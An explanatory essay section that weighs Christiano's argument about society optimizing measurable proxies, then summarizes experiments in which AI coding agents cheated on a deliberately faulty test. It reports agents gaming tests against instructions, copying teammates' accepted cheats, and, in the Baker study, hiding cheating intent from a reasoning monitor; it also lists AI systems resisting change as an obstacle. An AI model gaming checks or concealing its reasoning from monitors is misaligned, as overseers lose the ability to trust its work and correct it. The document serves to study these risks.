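### Christiano's argument and its critics

The models describe what happens when an optimizer pursues a fixed measure for long enough. Christiano's 2019 essay argues that a whole society could end up in that position. Its argument has four steps:

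1. Machine learning widens the gap between goals that give a quick score and goals that don't.
2. People and organizations that pursue measurable goals succeed more often, so they gain influence over time.
3. The measures come apart from what people want, and for a while people notice and repair them.
4. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to repair by thinking about it. They hand the repairs over to more trial and error, which again pursues something measurable.

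*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals will do much harm. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient method for solving a class of optimization problems. When he later used it to plan a diet, the computer's plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he went back to eating sensibly. According to the essay, people usually try a new method on everything, soon notice where it fails, and stop using it there. The essay also questions singling out measurability, since machine learning may be just as weak at other things, such as problems with little data.

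Dantzig's computer-generated diet is a poor precedent for goods like trust. He could see that the vinegar was a mistake before following the diet, and the computer could only recommend it. A loss of trust may go unnoticed for years, and an autonomous AI system acts without someone approving each step.

A better objection is that a system able to deceive voters or regulators for years would have to reason about as broadly as people do. Such a system could also understand a vague goal, such as helping Bob decide how to vote, so its developers wouldn't have to limit it to what they can count. Christiano replied that a system might learn to plan further ahead without learning to pursue what people want. The critics are right that advanced AI needn't be confined to simple scores, but developers still have to decide which answers to reward in training. In simulations by Williams and colleagues,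 a model trained on users' approval learned to manipulate some of those users.

Critics also doubt that competition favors measurable goals, because a company that maximizes this year's revenue may go bankrupt, and the largest companies have enough cash to resist short-term pressure. This objection is strong when the damage eventually reaches the company itself but weak when it is spread thinly over everyone else, because a company can do that kind of damage for decades and still grow.

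If the damage became serious, people could restrict the systems responsible, as they have restricted other harmful technologies. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, describes five obstacles:

- Companies and governments that give up a useful system alone may fall behind those that keep it.
- Those who profit from the systems will oppose new rules. Facebook, for example, spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019.
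- People may honestly disagree about whether things are getting worse, since many published figures will be improving.
- Society may no longer be able to function without the systems.
- The systems themselves may resist being changed.

In a comment on Clarke's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah says the most important obstacles to stopping are dependence on the systems and resistance from them. For goods that are hard to measure, though, honest disagreement may be the first obstacle, because the existing measures don't give people who want to stop the evidence they need.

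Christiano's claim that repairs will eventually fail is the hardest to assess. One commenter on the 2019 essay expected people to use more capable AI to improve their own reasoning, which would help them keep making repairs. Another expected them to use fairly reliable AI to build more reliable AI, and to undo damage such as news feeds designed to maximize clicks. Christiano was more optimistic than his argument suggests. He wrote in the same discussion that people would probably solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

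This hope depends on whether people can check the help they get. Officials can test an AI adviser's new way of counting crimes against a survey of victims, but they may have to judge its advice on preserving trust for the next generation by how convincing it sounds, which is another proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition also makes the disagreement more precise. If AI doubles the speed of drift, people have to find and correct it in half the time to keep the gap from growing.

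### AI agents and a faulty test

Recent experiments on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, show how some of them behave when a high score conflicts with what people want. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code that targeted particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test. Vaid ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

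When Luna agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. This told the agents what the measure rewarded, though the rule against cheating hadn't changed. When Vaid gave single agents the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

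Cheating also spread. When the team's shared record contained a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Agents may have taken the cheat as permission, as a working method to copy, or both. Permission clearly mattered, because agents copied the same code less often when it was labeled "rejected", though many still copied it.

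Several fixes helped but did not solve the problem. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the reviewed cheat copied it. After a warning from an honest agent, 20 percent of agents cheated if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, but 82 percent did if the record already showed it as accepted.

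Other results are more encouraging. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a known flaw in its tests, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

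Christiano's critics can cite Claude as evidence that an AI system can follow people's intentions even when a flawed score rewards something else. The other models support Christiano's worry, because they understood a plain rule and many broke it once they learned what the system would accept. Programmers can read the code and see that it is wrong, but an official who receives a rising index of public trust has nothing similar to inspect.

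Vaid also describes work by Baker and colleagues (2025) on a monitor that could detect cheating on programming tasks by reading AI agents' written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and optimized strongly, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention.
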